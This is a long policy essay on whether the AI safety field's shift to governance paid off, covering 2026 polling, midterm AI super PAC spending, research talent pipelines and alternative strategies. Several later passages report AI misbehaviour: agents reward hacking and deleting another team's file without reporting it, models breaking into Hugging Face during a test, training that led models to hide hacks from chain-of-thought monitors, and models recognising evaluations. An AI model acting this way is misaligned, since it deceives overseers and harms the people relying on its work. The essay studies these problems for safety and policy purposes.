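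The embarrassing stories Leicht warned about have been harder to find. He was thinking of large bills with unpopular provisions that hurt small companies, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on a few very large companies and mostly requires them to publish documents. The pro-market American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is far from the reaction Leicht feared, though it depended on advocates accepting much less than SB 1047 would have required. His warning was more useful as advice about how to write state laws than about whether to pursue them.

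State laws did create a problem he had not described. Because the field now had laws to defend, several of its groups opposed the June draft, even though the draft's federal provisions went well beyond any state law. They may get a better deal from the SAFE AI Act or its successors. If they don't, they will have protected three disclosure laws but given up a permanent federal testing body with ten times CAISI's original budget. Bullock warns that in the meantime executive agencies will keep making decisions about dangerous models case by case.

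## Public support and the 2026 elections

Defenders of the governance bet can point to a gain in public opinion that premise 4 overlooks, and that a president can't revoke as he can an executive order. On their account, the open letters, hearings and summits of 2023 persuaded people that AI could be dangerous and that governments may act on the danger, and this belief outlasted Biden's order.

To test the claim, we have to distinguish agreement, salience and legitimacy. Agreement is the share of people who tell pollsters that AI is risky or needs rules. Salience is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. Legitimacy is acceptance that the government may rightly act, even when doing so has drawbacks. Someone who believes that AI might kill everyone may still think the federal government has no right to regulate it, while someone who never thinks about AI may accept a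 law requiring testing as readily as food inspection.

### What people tell pollsters

As early as 2023, 76 percent of voters in a poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Republicans (78 percent) were about as likely to say so as Democrats (75 percent).

Politico found in 2026 that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent called it "almost certain", 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. Public First, a London polling firm and not the American campaign group of the same name, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. The timing was unusual because Amodei had called for a slowdown the day before the poll began, and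 Trump called the danger a hoax on its second day.

The result depends heavily on the wording. Politico's 63 percent falls to 37 percent without the people who answered "moderate". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters polled in late May and early June thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", but it takes very little conviction to be somewhat concerned about a potential threat.

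The wording also makes the trend hard to read, because the pollsters asked different questions and their results aren't comparable. Quinnipiac's 73 percent is close to the 76 percent of 2023, which would suggest that opinion has hardly moved in three years. But Longterm Wiki summarises a mid-2025 YouGov poll in which only 43 percent worried that AI could contribute to human extinction, which would suggest that concern rose 30 points in little more than a year.

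Americans are also not hostile to AI as such. In survey results from July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that almost half disagreed that creating AI would be wrong no matter what benefits it brought. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that people wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

### How much AI matters to voters

Leicht argued in 2025 that most people agreed with the AI safety field but few cared much. Jain's poll supports him. Only 6 percent of voters put AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter thought AI was likely to end humanity but still left it out of their top two. Either these voters think the danger is far off, or they believe in it less firmly than they believe that groceries are expensive.

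By the autumn AI mattered more, though how much more again depends on the question.

| Question | When | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words (New York Times/Siena) | October 2026 | Less than 0.5% |
| Most important problem facing the country (Reuters/Ipsos) | October 2026 | 3% |
| One of your two top issues (The Argument) | May–June 2026 | 6% |
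| A crucial or major factor in your vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | November 2026 | 56% |

The October figures come from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For the questions at the top of the table, respondents had to choose between issues, so AI competed with the economy, which 22 percent named in the Times/Siena poll. In the exit poll, voters could call any number of issues major factors, and the question combined AI with data centres. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters chose government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war.

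Hashim and colleagues still think the low numbers are remarkable for an issue that moved almost nobody's vote in 2024. AI ranked above education in the Reuters/Ipsos poll, and above crime and gun policy in the Times/Siena poll of battleground states. Campaigns also treated the issue as important, with technology and AI ranking sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First campaign network and Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that small groups of intense voters decide elections. Few voters put guns or abortion first either, but both issues have swung elections.

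### Whether people accept government action

The evidence for legitimacy is stronger. Quinnipiac asked whether companies developing AI should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86 percent said yes. Because the question mentioned the possible slowdown, it is a better test than asking whether safety is good. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports an October poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the administration's main argument for speed.

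Support falls as the proposed measures get stronger. In a Politico poll, 48 percent of respondents chose to pause AI development to reduce the risks, while 31 percent chose to continue it for the benefits. Even among Trump's voters, 44 percent chose the pause, though he had just ridiculed the policy.

People can accept government regulation of AI without trusting the current administration to do it. In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Industry self-regulation has even less support, because 74 percent told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trump's September accord relies mainly on those leaders' promises.

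### What happened in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) counted seven Senate seats taken from Republicans, including Kansas and South Carolina, and cited an NBC projection that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993. Democrats also won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reported that all three winners had campaigned on hard-line positions against data centres.

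AI money reached these races mostly through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Published totals differ by a factor of more than four because they count different things:

- Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million on federal races, but White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, attributes $170.5 million of that to crypto.
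- The AI part was $79 million across 68 seats, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports from White's tracker. It includes groups that want more regulation as well as those that want less.
- Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses another tracker with a total of $72.3 million up to 6 November, of which industry-backed groups spent $27.9 million and groups favouring regulation $44.4 million.
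- In mid-August, Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*, gave $55.5 million spent and $107 million raised. Leading the Future, the largest industry network, had announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Money raised is not money spent, and a network's announcement can cover affiliates that a tracker leaves out.

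Gage's breakdown shows that pro-regulation groups spent about 61 percent of the AI money, a fact that the story of a rich industry buying an election leaves out.

Most industry money in competitive races went to the losing side, as was widely reported. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. This is weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of the money on the losing side was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, the losing side received less than $11 million, and the winning side more than twice as much. The count also includes some spending by groups that favour AI regulation.

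Leading the Future's own record is a better test, and it is poor. According to Gage, the network lost all three competitive general elections it entered. The most expensive was in South Carolina, where it spent between $3.2 million and $4.8 million, depending on the source, to support Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the network's other money went to safe seats. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it had reported no new donations for the third quarter. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

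Public First, the main network supporting AI regulation, had mixed results in the general election. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's non-profit arm. The winners Public First backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and was elected to the House. The network had already lost its most expensive race in June, the Democratic primary for a New York House seat. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network could claim that voters had rejected the issue.

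Two newer groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, spent against politicians they considered too close to the industry. Their supporters advertise a record of eleven for eleven, but this counts Ohio's Jon Husted twice because both groups targeted him, so ten politicians lost.

### Whether voters chose AI safety

Public First backed candidates in both parties who were sympathetic to regulation, so its results come close to a natural experiment. All four of the Democrats Gage names won, but only one of the five Republicans she names did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Party seems to have mattered far more than support for AI regulation, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. If voters had mainly rewarded that support, the Republicans should have done better.

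The same problem affects the perfect record of the two newer groups, since most of their targets were Republicans. The exception is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. A Democratic wave can't explain his defeat, though many other factors could have decided a single race.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) offers a larger sample. The magazine's staff had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. This is evidence that support for AI hurt them only if boosters were rarer among the Republicans who kept their seats, and even then, swing districts differ from safe ones in many other ways. A more useful finding is that the two parties' average scores were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, and differed widely only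 on data centres. Voters therefore could not have learned much about a candidate's views on AI safety from the candidate's party.

Voters also decided on data centres directly, and went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. These were the clearest results of the night, but they have little to do with whether AI models are safe. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still oppose a data centre that raises her electricity bill. A local ban may also just move the data centre to the next county.

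Even the partisan effect of data centres was limited. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls that most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Voters probably treat data centres as a separate issue from AI, which would reconcile this advantage with the October finding that few people preferred either party on AI.

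AI could still have tipped some races. If half a percent of voters switched from the Republican to the Democrat because of AI alone, the margin would move by one percentage point, since each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. That would decide only very close races. But if AI changed the vote of one in 20 of the 56 percent who called it a major factor, always in the same direction, the margin would move by 5.6 points. Polls of this kind can't show which scenario is closer to the truth. Hashim and colleagues predicted before the vote that no candidate could credibly claim to have won or lost because of AI, and nothing in the results contradicts that prediction.

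### Where the concern came from

Commentators tended to read the results as support for their own causes. Kleinman (2026) announced in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, that "the pro-human movement is winning". Mansoor (2026) interpreted the results in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* as a revolt against technology oligarchs and against data centres that use up water and give off heat.

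Household costs and jobs seem the most likely main causes. In February 2026, before the alarm over Mythos, Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) described voters as increasingly worried that AI would raise energy costs and take jobs. The ads against Graham accused her of caring more about a data centre than about living expenses. In the Associated Press poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. Jain's poll suggests that such worries come from experience. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

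Distrust of technology companies also came early. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that between April and August 2025 most people did not trust AI to be safe or helpful, and a growing number thought it was making the world worse. Leading the Future launched that August, so its advertising can't have caused the distrust.

The effect of the models themselves on public opinion is harder to assess. Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face put loss of control in the news, and the September warnings kept it there. Yet 53 percent told Quinnipiac in late September that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The same respondents were more worried about people using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents acting by themselves (33 percent). Still, a third of the country is a large share for a fear that seemed like science fiction a few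 years ago, and power bills can't explain it.

The AI safety field has its best claim to influence here. It had been describing loss of control for years, so the idea was already available when a model broke into another company. It also supplied people who could explain the danger, such as Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who warned in a Montana campaign ad that AI might cause human extinction. But company leaders probably reached more people than any advocacy group did, and about half of Politico's respondents thought those leaders sincerely believed their warnings. Some of these leaders got their fears from the AI safety field, but mostly long before it turned to governance.

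Without AI safety's turn to governance, the ballot measures would almost certainly have gone the same way and Democrats would still have won. Large majorities would probably still have favoured safety standards, since they already feared AI in 2023, when the field's advocacy had only just begun. The main things missing would be Wiener's record, the bills that candidates could point to, and some of the organisations that campaigned for them. The Public First network got its money largely from Anthropic, but its leader also leads an advocacy group that safety donors helped fund.

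So public support survived the reversal, but it adds only a little to the surviving share, because the governance bet created little of that support. The elections may still help the field more than voters intended, because politicians act on what they think voters meant. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer (2026) argued two days after the vote that the party had lost ground on AI safety in particular and should write Trump's accord into law before 2028. If enough Republicans accept his reading, it hardly matters that many of their voters were thinking about electricity.

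## What more technical research would have achieved

Premise 6 is that the people who worked to establish new laws and testing bodies might have reduced risk more by doing technical safety research. It holds only if research organisations had room for more people and money in 2023 and 2024, the extra research would have produced something useful, and the companies that build AI would have been willing to use it.

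### Room for more researchers

In the winter of 2023–24, 429 people applied to the MATS mentorship programme, which accepted 63 (15 percent). The organisers wrote that the applicants they narrowly rejected were generally quite talented, and that they couldn't afford to admit as many people as the mentors wanted. They had already cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which paid for about 18 more places. With a larger budget, they could have trained more researchers straight away.

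Mentors' time was also scarce. For 95 percent of the mentors, taking on another trainee would have meant less progress on their own projects, so the field would have lost some experienced researchers' work by training more newcomers. The programme had about three trainees per mentor, and at that ratio 200 extra newcomers would have needed more than 60 mentors, about three times as many as it had.

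The supply of mentors grew later. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that 115 people applied to be mentors and 57 mentors supported 98 fellows. Its *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors and 120 fellows for the following year, and its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the number of applications.

| Cohort | Applications | Share offered a place | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
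| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 15% | 63 | 20 to 23 | About 3 |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 5.7% | About 120 | About 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors grew four- or fivefold in two and a half years, while the number of fellows only doubled. The mentor shortage of 2023 was therefore not permanent, although some of the later mentors work on policy. But funders could not have ended it within a few months, because a good mentor needs research experience first.

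The programme's falling acceptance rate is weaker evidence of wasted talent than it looks. In 2026, about 6 percent of applicants who chose the experimental research track received an offer, compared with about 4 percent of those who chose policy and strategy. If a low acceptance rate were a sign of neglect, policy would have been more neglected than experimental research.

By late 2025, a shortage of supervisors limited research organisations more than a shortage of money did. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations with funding still could not grow quickly because each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so they hired people who needed almost no supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical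 staff in the 2025 headcount. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled.

So research could have absorbed more people in 2023, but probably dozens rather than hundreds. Governance was also short of experienced people. The same review suggests the field needed political operators and people who understood both policy and the technology.

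### Money and access to models

Research groups outside the AI companies had trouble raising money in this period. In December 2024, Todd wrote in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth since ChatGPT. More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was stretched enough to miss small new organisations, individual researchers and projects that needed a quick decision. For a time after November 2022, only one of its employees worked mainly on funding technical research.

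Some people who wanted to do research had no organisation to join. They could apply for a grant to work alone, but *There should be more AI safety orgs* calls independent research a band-aid, since most people are more productive in a team and such grants were hard to get. It also argues that the field undercounted its potential recruits, because experienced engineers at technology companies would have joined a safety organisation but would not have given up a job for the uncertainty of independent work.

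Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, now accepts part of this criticism. It describes itself as "playing catch-up" on technical research and is glad that a smaller, independent fund was already supporting such work.

On the other hand, Open Philanthropy's Favaloro had found few excellent proposals that were ready to fund. Money could still have been short if good proposals appear only after a funder asks for them, as the UK institute's experience suggests. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in the first round of a programme launched in July 2025. The institute shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. Many came from fields such as economics and mathematics, so a grantmaker looking for established safety researchers would have missed them.

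Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a request for proposals issued earlier that year, had a similar purpose. It asked for only 300 words at first and welcomed people who had barely thought about the listed topics. Open Philanthropy planned to spend $40 million and had substantially more available if the applications were good enough. It could probably have made a smaller call in 2023 if it had employed the staff to read the applications.

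The British programme is hard to classify as either research or governance. A government institute runs it, with £27 million from a coalition that includes Canadian and Australian public bodies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This research money might not exist without the push for government institutes in 2023.

Researchers also need computing power and models worth studying. Many of the behaviours that worry safety researchers barely appear in small models, and companies publish some of their own findings late or not at all, so an outsider can spend months on a problem that a company has already solved. OpenAI offered $10 million for outside research through its *Superalignment Fast Grants*, and half of each $150,000 student fellowship was for computing and other research expenses. But funding doesn't give researchers access to an unreleased model unless the company agrees, so 200 extra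 outside researchers would all have faced this limit.

### Moving 200 people

A calculation shows what a large shift of staff might have done. Suppose that the field has 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, roughly the 2025 headcount, and that the output of each group grows with the square root of its size. This is a simple way to represent diminishing returns, since a group has to be four times as large to produce twice as much. Moving 200 people from governance to research changes output as follows:

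- Research: √(800/600) ≈ 1.15, a gain of 15 percent.
- Governance: √(300/500) ≈ 0.77, a loss of 23 percent.

The move is worthwhile only if 15 percent of the field's research is worth more than 23 percent of its governance work, which means research as a whole would have to be worth more than about 1.5 times as much as governance. The table gives this break-even ratio under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Research | Governance | Research must be worth |
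|---|---|---|---|
| Square root in both, 200 people move | +15% | −23% | 1.5 times governance |
| Square root in both, 50 people move | +4% | −5% | 1.3 times |
| No diminishing returns, 200 move | +33% | −40% | 1.2 times |
| Mentor shortage: research grows with the cube root | +10% | −23% | 2.2 times |
| Each person who moves is half as productive as a typical researcher | +8% | −23% | 2.8 times |

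In every row, someone who thinks research is worth three times as much as governance should favour the move, and someone who thinks they are worth about the same should reject it. The formula therefore does not settle the argument, but it shows how highly a critic must value research, relative to governance, to favour a large transfer.

The square root is an assumption, and it could be wrong for several reasons. Research may depend on a few exceptional people, in which case 200 typical researchers would add much less than 15 percent. The MATS organisers held a similar view, expecting most of the programme's impact to come from its most promising trainees. If research is limited by access to models, extra staff might add almost nothing. They could also add more than the square root implies, because one person who starts a productive line of research gives many others something useful to do.

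The loss to governance could also be smaller than 23 percent. Governance would lose little if a machine learning engineer who writes mediocre policy briefs left. Such people were the best candidates for a move to technical research, and there were probably far fewer than 200 of them.

### What the research delivered

Extra researchers in 2023 and 2024 would probably have joined the projects that were popular then. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* at that time were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research. Mechanistic interpretability means examining a neural network's internal parts to work out how it produces its answers. A black-box evaluation tests a model's behaviour without looking inside.

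Trainees had similar preferences. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 percent of the presentations at MATS featured interpretability, and the organisers planned to reduce that share. Doubling the programme that winter would have produced much more interpretability research, unless the new mentors had very different interests.

It is not obvious that more technical research would have been worthwhile. The participant who described the field's mid-2024 plan wrote in April 2026 that ambitious technical research had mostly not succeeded. The examples included interpretability, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to extract models' internal knowledge and explain their behaviour mathematically, singular learning theory (a mathematical approach to how networks learn), and proposals for AI "scientists" that would explain the world without pursuing goals of their own. Work on all of these continues,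 but none had produced a large success by then.

This is one person's judgement after only two years, and basic research often takes longer. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is still developing its version of an AI scientist. UK AISI describes a design in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible. Nobody knows yet whether this will work. Still, the record is evidence against the claim that more money for ambitious research in 2023 would have brought a breakthrough by 2026. Someone with very short timelines would have needed one by then.

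Less ambitious work did better. According to *Have we already lost*, one reason for optimism is that practical methods, developed by trial and error on existing models, had kept working at higher levels of ability than some people expected. Models were still bad at acting covertly without much prompting. Their written reasoning was fairly honest and useful to monitors, and nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a developer's internal work. A reader replied that this was at best consistent with a well-known pessimistic forecast, in which systematic scheming begins only with more capable models. Three months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which showed that a model could do serious damage without fitting the old idea of a patient schemer.

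Tests from December 2026 support the view that developers can greatly reduce some kinds of bad behaviour. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measured reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to get a good score without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company tested each model in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeated every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

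OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of the scenarios, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The title of Cawley (2026) gives the reason for caring about such small offences: *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

A gap this wide suggests that models can become more capable without cheating heavily. It does not show which training methods made the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. A low rate of cheating on the test also does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. *Have we already lost* notes growing evidence that models recognise when they are being evaluated, and they may behave better when they do.

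Much of the optimism about monitoring rests on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a model writes that it plans to tamper with a test, a person or another model can catch it. Google found an example of how training can weaken this advantage when it analysed a small run, unconnected to any product, that had trained the model's written reasoning directly and not just its solutions.

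Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training:

- the frequency of words about hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61 percent;
- features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

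Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google had hidden the model's thoughts, so the direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the silence about hacking.

If hacking rose by the same 26 percent, there would be 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The hacks the model didn't mention in its reasoning would rise from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. Someone who relied on that reasoning to track hacking would think it had fallen slightly, when it had risen by about a quarter.

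The finding comes from one small run and one comparison, but the lesson is easy to apply, because a developer only has to avoid putting such pressure on the reasoning. Google found it by analysing a training run it already had, which makes it a good example of useful research that outsiders could not easily have done.

The written record may become less useful even without such pressure. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, had said that transformative models would probably need to reason in ways they did not put into words. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). A method that worked well on 2025 models may therefore work less well on 2027 models.

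Measurement can also come too late. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, a skill that could let a model hide its plans from a monitor. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. More people working on evaluations might have built it sooner, which is a modest benefit but a much more plausible one than a complete solution to alignment.

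### Whether companies would have used it

A safety method reduces risk only if the developers of the most capable models adopt it. The MATS interviews describe two jobs at these companies. Researchers try out new ideas, and engineers turn some of them into part of a product. The engineers have to make a model safer without making it worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Outsiders can't study this work, and companies mostly give it to their existing engineers. So an extra researcher at a university or non-profit could have invented a good method but had no say in whether these companies used it.

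Commercial incentives probably explain much of what companies adopt. Companies have reason to reduce reward hacking, because few customers want an agent that deletes a colleague's files. OpenAI and Anthropic might have worked hard on that problem even if the AI safety field had never existed. But if a model can solve harder problems by reasoning in a form people can't read, a company that insists on readable reasoning falls behind one that does not.

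In a 2025 paper, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and others asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to report the results. Constantin writes that Pachocki has since warned against racing to build models that nobody can monitor. Yet OpenAI made the model that prompted the September debate. Research can identify a danger and persuade senior people at a company without removing the competitive pressure to ignore it.

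Outside research has still reached companies. From 2023 Redwood Research, a small non-profit laboratory, developed AI control, an approach that involves designing safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. About three years later, Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon included a section on AI control and another on models that recognise tests and deliberately do badly in them. Both topics would have seemed exotic to most of the industry in 2022.

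Companies' own safety teams are a less dependable route. *Have we already lost* counts it as good news that most of the teams at leading developers still exist and many have grown, but OpenAI's record is worse. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, a *New Yorker* investigation found that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team, which was responsible for working out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and its AGI-readiness team, which was responsible for preparing for human-level AI. OpenAI had also dropped safety from the main activities on its tax filings. Hours after the investigation was published, the company announced a fellowship for outside safety researchers.

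More research staff in 2023 would also have meant more staff at Anthropic. The participant who reviewed the mid-2024 plan believes that Anthropic employed the largest share of the field's talent, weighted by skill, in 2024 and a clear majority by 2026. But the 2025 headcount listed only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic out of about 620 in the field, and even if the true number was three times as high, it would be only about a sixth of the total. The claim could still be right if the best researchers count for many times as much as typical ones, or if it includes people at Anthropic who don't work on safety.

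Concentrating safety researchers at one company makes it easier for that company to adopt their work. A researcher at Anthropic can study its newest models and talk to the people who train them. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, or profit distorts its judgement, there are fewer able people elsewhere to say so. Cheng pointed out in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic's public roadmap of safety priorities contained no goal for alignment. The roadmap covers only some of the company's priorities, so the omission does not mean that Anthropic had stopped working on alignment, but outsiders had no published target to judge that work against.

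Good methods don't automatically spread to competitors. In the Gray Swan tests, other developers' models cheated far more often than the best ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. The other developers may not have known how to do better, in which case more research could help. They may also have had other priorities, in which case they would need pressure from customers, investors or governments.

Premise 6 is doubtful here because it treats research and governance as rivals. The 2025 paper called for a report on monitoring, and under the European Union's code of practice, developers file that report with the AI Office. Officials thereby gave companies a reason to measure what researchers had identified. Suppose research reduces risk only to the extent that governance gets companies to use it, so the total effect is the product of the two. In the earlier example, moving 200 people to research would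 then give 1.15 × 0.77 ≈ 0.89, a loss of 11 percent. Multiplying overstates the dependence, since companies adopt some methods without any pressure, but adding the two kinds of work understates it.

Evaluations are the clearest case of technical work that also serves governance. A company can use a test for hacking ability to check whether its safeguards are adequate, and a government can use the same test to decide which models need attention. If more researchers had been developing evaluations in 2021 and 2022, Biden's executive order might not have had to rely on computing power as a stand-in for danger. Critics of the turn to governance can fairly say that the field should have built more of these tests before asking for rules that depended on them.

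### The case for starting earlier

The argument for more early research is stronger if it rests on how long researchers take to train. The interviews of late 2025 found a shortage of experienced people who could choose good projects and supervise others. Employers also expected AI to do much of the junior technical work within two to five years, which would make experience and judgement more valuable. Someone who entered the field in early 2023 would have had three years of experience by early 2026, and no amount of money in 2026 can immediately produce more people with that experience.

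The 15 percent gain from moving 200 people also looks larger when expressed as time. If the number of technical researchers doubles every three years, as it did between 2022 and 2025 by the simplest count, a field with a third more researchers is about 15 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. For someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028, that is a large part of the time available. This assumes that the extra people arrive early, stay in the field and don't slow its later growth by taking up mentors' time.

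Many trainees did stay. According to MATS, 80 percent of the people who finished the programme before 2025 now work on AI safety or security, and 10 percent co-founded organisations or start-ups in the area. One of these is Apollo Research. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in a MATS recruitment post that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened" without the programme. Recruiters choose flattering quotations, but a founder is well placed to judge this.

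If the organisers had been able to double the winter 2023–24 cohort, about 50 of the 63 extra people would still be in the field at the same rates, and six would have co-founded an organisation. The true gain would be smaller, because 37 percent of the actual cohort said they would have spent that winter on alignment research anyway, and the extra trainees would have been people the mentors ranked lower. A gain of 20 to 30 researchers and perhaps two or three new organisations seems reasonable.

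An early start may matter less than it seems. Some research goes out of date when the models change. Berger thought that better models had made technical research more fruitful, which implies that the same project could achieve more in 2025 than in 2023. AI systems may also eventually do much of the research themselves, as the mid-2024 plan assumed. In October 2026, Google reported that AI was automating some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and it saw no significant acceleration of the whole process. If that changes soon, a 15-month head start in human research will matter less, although someone will still have to judge whether the AI systems' safety research is any good.

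A larger training programme would also have been cheap. At $30 an hour, stipends for 63 more people would have cost about $300,000 a month, before housing, offices and computing. Funders could have paid for the extra trainees without cutting any of the $18.4 million in governance grants made in 2023 or moving policy staff to other work. The main sacrifice would have been technical research, because most of the mentors would have had to give up some of their own.

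## Whether a different governance strategy would have done better

The AI safety field may have been right to invest heavily in governance but wrong in the kind of governance work it chose. Critics have suggested four other approaches: building government institutions and leaving binding rules for later, winning over Republicans, building a public movement, and preparing for the next crisis. The essays and posts arguing for them came out after Trump's election in November 2024, when the writers already knew part of what had gone wrong. A fair test has to consider what each approach would have required in 2023.

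### Institutions first, rules later

Leicht argued in December 2024 that advocates should have used the first policy window to build and fund the AI safety institutes and write them into law, and left binding rules until the risks were more tangible. Companies fight regulation, but a new testing institute meets much less resistance, because most disputes are about its powers and not about whether it should exist. Its staff can then build expertise and a reputation, so that officials listen to them when interest returns. Leicht thought the institutes had mostly avoided party politics, except where governments had tied them to contentious regulation. The EU's AI Office attracted criticism that was really about the AI Act, and the American institute suffered from its link to Biden's executive order.

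People could have reached this view without hindsight. In February 2023, Karnofsky asked governments to build expertise and keep their options open. LawAI, a legal research institute, has since announced a related essay, *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock. The essay starts from the dilemma that too much regulation could forfeit AI's benefits while too little could be disastrous for public safety.

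In 2023 advocates would have needed Congress to give the institute a legal basis and a lasting budget. Congress might have refused, but this was a smaller request than a law imposing duties on companies. Advocates would also have had to stop pressing for reporting requirements and, in 2024, for SB 1047.

The best evidence for Leicht is that Trump cancelled Biden's reporting rule on his first day but kept the institute. But California's SB 53, also a binding rule, has survived because a legislature passed it. Leicht's advice to write things into law therefore looks better than his advice to wait.

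A variation on the earlier worked example shows how close the choice could have been. Suppose a rule made by executive order is worth 1 if politics stays friendly and 0 if it turns hostile. An institute is worth only 0.6 if politics stays friendly, but keeps 80 percent of that value if it turns hostile. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the rule is worth 0.5 on average and the institute 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.54. The institute is worth more only if the chance of a hostile turn is above about 45 percent. These numbers are invented, and advocates did not have to choose, since they had both for more than a year.

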